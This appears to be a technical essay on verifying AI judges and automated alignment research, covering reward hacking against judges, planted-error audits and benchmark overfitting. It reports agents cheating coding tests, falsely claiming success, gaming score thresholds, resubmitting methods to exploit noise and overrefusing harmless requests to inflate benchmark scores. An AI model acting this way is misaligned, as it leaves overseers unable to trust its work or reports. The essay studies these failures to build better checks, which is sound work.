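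Landesberg tested a similar rule for choosing among four answers, consulting the reference labels for the quarter of prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest. Average quality was 0.796, compared with 0.795 when the prompts were chosen at random and 0.834 when the most valuable ones were chosen. It worked better to ask the judge for a 95% interval around each score and consult the labels where the intervals were widest. On a subset of 500 prompts, this captured 26% of the possible gain over random choice, compared with 5% when using the score gap. The intervals contained the reference value only 74% of the time, so they are more useful for ranking cases than as literal probabilities.

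### Auditing clear passes

The firm should reserve some of its editors' time for auditing a random sample of high-scoring reports. In the example, 37% of accepted reports scoring 9 or more contain an invented source, so auditing ten of them has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 2% had the fault, ten audits would have an 18% chance of finding it, and the firm would need a sample as large as validation calls for. Audits also cover reports from a writing agent that has learned to score just above the band sent for review.

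An audit stops few bad reports directly. It mainly helps the firm identify a fault and then write a specific check for it. For example, a program that looks up every cited source would catch invented ones whatever score the judge gave the report, and would cost much less than an editor. The writer may then drift towards another fault that neither the judge nor the program detects, so the audits have to continue.

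### Keeping a judge out of the optimisation

A second judge that plays no part in retrying, selection or training can act as an alarm. If its scores stay flat while the first judge's scores rise, the system is probably exploiting the first judge. The alarm is only as sensitive as the two judges' errors are independent. In the normal model, suppose both judges have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of ρ. For reports selected on the first judge's score s, the second judge's expected score is (1 + ρ)s/2, while expected true quality is s/2. The gap between the two judges is therefore

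(1 − ρ) × the real overstatement

The firm's accepted reports score 8.64 on average, but their true quality averages 7.32. If the two judges' errors were independent, the second judge's scores would also average 7.32, and the firm would see the whole overstatement. If the errors had a correlation of 0.56, the value Hossain and colleagues found for yes-or-no errors among frontier judges, the second judge's scores would average about 8.06, and the firm would see less than half of the overstatement.

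Zhou's experiment included such a judge, a larger model from the writer's family that had no role in the reward. As the writer trained against the panel of three, this judge went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. An operator relying on it would have believed the writer was improving. An open-weight judge might share fewer errors with a frontier judge, but the open-weight judges in Hossain and colleagues' comparison were right on only 66% of pairs, compared with 89% for the frontier judges.

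Holding back a different kind of check is better. An answer key exposed the problem in Zhou's experiment, and a hidden test suite exposed it in Gozel's. For reports, the equivalent is the monthly sample of expert labels, which the firm must not also use to choose between writers or prompts.

### Retraining the judge

The firm can also label optimised outputs and teach the judge to recognise their faults. Take the trained writer from the validation example, 60% of whose reports were good and most of whose bad reports had subtle faults. Suppose retraining raises the share of subtle faults that the judge catches from 40% to 90%. The false acceptance rate falls from 48.4% to

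0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 8.4%

and precision recovers from 75% to 94%.

This improvement can last if the writer stays fixed, but if the firm keeps training the writer against the new judge, the faults that the new judge misses will spread too. Yu and colleagues argue that improving a reward model can't solve the problem, because good responses are easy to collect but nobody can list every way of exploiting the model. They did not test this claim. The judges that Singh and colleagues trained on stronger models' answers improved, but no one had optimised those answers against the judges.

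Each cycle needs two sets of expert labels, one to retrain the judge and a fresh one to measure it. A firm that plans to keep training should work in short rounds and measure the false acceptance rate after each. It should also keep examples of older faults in the judge's training data, in case those faults return.

### Matching remedies to symptoms

The table gives the first change to try for each symptom. When several symptoms occur together and one points to a blind spot, the firm should address the blind spot before raising the threshold or adding votes.

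| Symptom | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same report passes on one scoring and fails on the next | Judge noise | Average several scores for reports near the threshold |
| Verdicts are stable, but many reports just above the threshold fall slightly short | Threshold too low for the judge's accuracy | Raise the threshold, or have people review borderline reports |
| Many drafts tie for the top score | Coarse scores | Compare drafts in pairs, in both orders, and test this at the intended n |
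| The share of good reports levels off or falls in the top score band | Blind spot | Audit high scorers, then add a specific check for the fault |
| Quality falls as n grows | Unreliable scores for unusual outputs | Lower n, or penalise unusual outputs |
| Precision falls on later attempts | Hard tasks make up more of the later passes | Lower the retry cap and send the remaining tasks to people |
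| The judge accepts wrong answers to problems that it can solve | The judge relies on the answer it is shown | Make the judge commit to its own answer first |
| The judge accepts wrong answers to problems that it can't solve | Lack of competence | Use tests, an answer key, experts or a more competent judge |
| Several judges agree with each other but not with experts | Shared blind spots | Replace some of the judges with a different kind of check |
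| The pass rate rises but held-back expert labels show no improvement | The writer is exploiting the judge | Pause the optimisation, label new outputs, then retrain or replace the judge |

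## Checking accepted work when the right answer is unknown

Every error rate reported so far was measured using a check more reliable than the judge. Some work has no such check, including alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI agents have begun to do this research. If an agent concludes that a powerful new model is safe, nobody can responsibly test that conclusion by releasing the model and waiting to see whether it does harm.

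### The argument about reviewers' approval

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which agents take over a growing share of alignment research. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

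Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one. Training on human feedback rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so it removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves mostly the ones they are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the mistakes and isn't trying to hide them.

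| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong | Argued, with examples from the history of science |
| Optimising for approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss | Argued for alignment research; measured for AI judges on tasks with known answers |
| Agents present failed work as successful | Measured on coding tasks |
| These errors are harder to spot than those in human research | Argued |
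| Later research will not expose the errors in time | Argued |

The measurements for the second step come from the training experiments described earlier. For the third step, Bowkis and colleagues cite two developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The developers could count these failures because they knew no honest solution existed. The figures show that agents overstate their work, but they don't measure how often an expert would be fooled. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

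They expect this to change partly because agents make unfamiliar mistakes. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and may come to rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Human reviewers miss many errors even when nobody has optimised the work for their approval. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which peer reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found an average of between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors deliberately included in papers. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which no reviewer found more than five of eight errors. These studies support the claim that review is unreliable, but they don't measure how much worse optimisation makes it.

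An assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Suppose the odds that a model is scheming start at even, and each of ten papers halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless in that case, the probability is

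0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%

This is about 50 times higher. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions like this.

In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes in accepted work. But a developer who trusts a wrong safety assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Researchers could discount all AI-written work, which would make them slower but less overconfident. However, they can't measure the error rate of that work, so they wouldn't know how much to discount it.

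### When the reviewer is a model

The reviewers in this argument are people. If a model replaces them, the writer can easily submit thousands of drafts, which gives it far more chances to find a weakness in the reviewer. The model may also miss the same errors as the writer. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that model judges were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people.

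A model may recognise mistakes that people find unfamiliar, and it may be the better reviewer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4-based critics with experienced contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. The critics caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. They also reported bugs that did not exist, but did so less often when they worked together with contractors.

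An operator can run a fixed model reviewer on thousands of known errors, which would be impractical with human reviewers. This makes the model easier to test, but also easier to optimise against.

### Automated researchers with public benchmarks

Anthropic has tried automating a part of alignment research that does not depend on reviewers' approval. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models:

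- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, or complying with harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the real goal
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their scores and code.

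For each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The program also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The share of the gap closed by the winning methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

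Chen and colleagues cite the warning from Bowkis and colleagues but consider their own setting comparatively safe because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". However, a benchmark is also an automated judge, made up of a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule, which is sometimes another language model's verdict. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure and kept the highest-scoring one, so the winning scores are subject to the optimizer's curse, as the paper acknowledges.

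The researchers therefore checked whether the improvements carried over to other tests. For each failure, they used a benchmark that the agents never saw, with new scenarios, subjects or formats. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke the failure and a model scores the responses. In addition, they applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

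The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Petri scores improved for almost every failure and conversation length, and the improvements persisted in the larger models. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of the benchmarks they were optimising.

### Limits of the held-out checks

A further experiment shows that a single held-out benchmark can mislead an operator into concluding that a fix is general. The researchers repeated the work on prompt injection but scored the agents on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%.

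Three teams then worked on jailbreaks, each optimising a different benchmark. All three improved their own score, but the average change on benchmarks they had not optimised was within 0.03 of zero. A model could also score well by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. On the HarmBench benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for this closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. The wider success therefore seems to depend on combining several benchmarks and checks, not just on replacing people with a benchmark.

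For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking, and the highest-scoring methods were also not much safer than average ones. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

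The middle-ranked methods already gave most of the benefit. Beyond that point, the benchmarks may have provided no further useful information, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which. The model trained with the lowest-ranked deception method improved on every benchmark, but under audit it was less honest than the untrained model.

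Some of the winning methods came close to the limits of the other requirements. With the study's sample sizes, the check on general abilities could detect only drops of about 11 to 13 percentage points or more. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

A week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters shows this more clearly. The agents optimised Petri scores directly, subject to a limit on how often the model refused harmless requests. The winning submission only just met the limit, and every submission with a better safety score exceeded it. The bunching argument predicts this kind of pressure towards a threshold. Because the agents had optimised Petri scores, Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

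Monitors flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main study. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that noise might raise its score. None of the 39 became a winning method, but the count includes only the cases the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases and was also the model doing the research.

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Their results therefore don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, who are concerned with research that has no such measure. The results do show that part of alignment research can be moved out of that category if somebody first builds several good benchmarks.

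### Substitutes for a known answer

For the remaining work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing review methods on similar tasks whose answers are known, but they do not run these tests.

One option is to use tasks that specialists can check but the reviewers can't. Suppose an AI system writes statistical analyses and revises them until reviewers without statistical training accept them, and statisticians then check the accepted analyses. The share with errors shows how far the reviewers' approval can be trusted when a system optimises for it. The programming experiments described earlier used a fuller test suite for the same kind of check.

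Such a test measures the gap between novices and specialists, so it can only catch errors that the statisticians are able to find. The gap between the best specialists and the truth may be larger or involve different mistakes.

The operator can also give agents a question that researchers settled after the agents' training data ends, then compare the accepted conclusions with the known result. Few such questions exist for a recent model, and using an older model to get more of them means testing a weaker agent. Settled questions may also be easier to check than open ones.

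A correct conclusion doesn't prove that the research was sound. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, sound projects always get them right, and unsound projects get them right half the time. If 20 of 100 accepted conclusions are wrong, about 40 of the projects were unsound, and an operator who counted only wrong conclusions would miss about 20 of those 40.

### Planted errors

An operator can also plant errors in a piece of work and count how many the reviewer catches. This doesn't require knowing what else is wrong with the work. If c is the catch rate and the reviewer also finds D real errors, the estimated number of real errors missed is

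D × (1 − c) / c

Suppose the firm plants 50 errors in its reports. The reviewer catches 40 of them, or 80%, and also finds 24 real errors. Assuming the reviewer catches real errors at the same rate, the firm estimates that 6 remain. But if the reviewer catches only 40% of real errors, 36 remain.

The reviewer is likely to catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones, because optimisation has already removed the real errors it tends to notice. Suppose the reviewer catches 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If the firm plants equal numbers of each, it will catch 57.5% of them. Now suppose the writer's drafts contain 100 real errors of each kind, and the writer fixes every error the reviewer reports. After one review, 5 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones remain. On a second reading, the reviewer would catch about 24% of these, or none if it always misses the same ones.

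Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones, even without optimisation. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review hardware designs containing either real mistakes by code-writing models, which nobody had optimised to escape these reviewers, or small artificial changes. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). A test with artificial bugs alone would have understated the miss rate for real bugs by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they are embedded in code that a model generated to look right, while an artificial bug changes one visible detail.

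The catch rate also depends on who plants the errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt was too easy for the AI reviewers, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information instead of adding mistakes. Individual systems then caught between 30 and 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven missed errors were all deletions. The formula for missed errors fails for a type of error that no reviewer catches, because c is zero.

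*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) checked its planted errors to make sure that reviewers could find them, whereas optimising against a judge favours errors that the judge misses. Planted errors can still be hard to find. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best AI reviewer reported only 27% of the errors inserted into 115 papers.

The firm should give the reviewer the same instructions in the test as in its gate, because instructions can affect how well it finds errors. *FLAWS* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 found flaws more reliably when told to look for errors than when asked for a general review. The firm should count an error as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but named the real defect in only 41%. The test should also include sound work, because a reviewer that rejects everything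 would catch every planted error. The 12 models together rejected 325 of 1,368 correct designs.

One remedy is to select planted errors that are hard to catch. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that a model critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this requirement strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Their comparison set of natural bugs was biased towards easier bugs, since it contained only those that a person had already caught.

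Planting the errors before optimisation begins would be a closer match. The firm could insert one error into each of 100 first drafts and run its usual revision loop without telling the writer. If 30 drafts pass the gate with the error still in place, the firm can give those 30 to a second reviewer. If the reviewer catches 6 of the errors, its catch rate on errors that have survived the loop is 20%, however well it does on fresh ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

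Tests that use planted errors cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a high catch rate can't establish that the accepted work is sound. A low catch rate is still enough reason to reject a reviewer.
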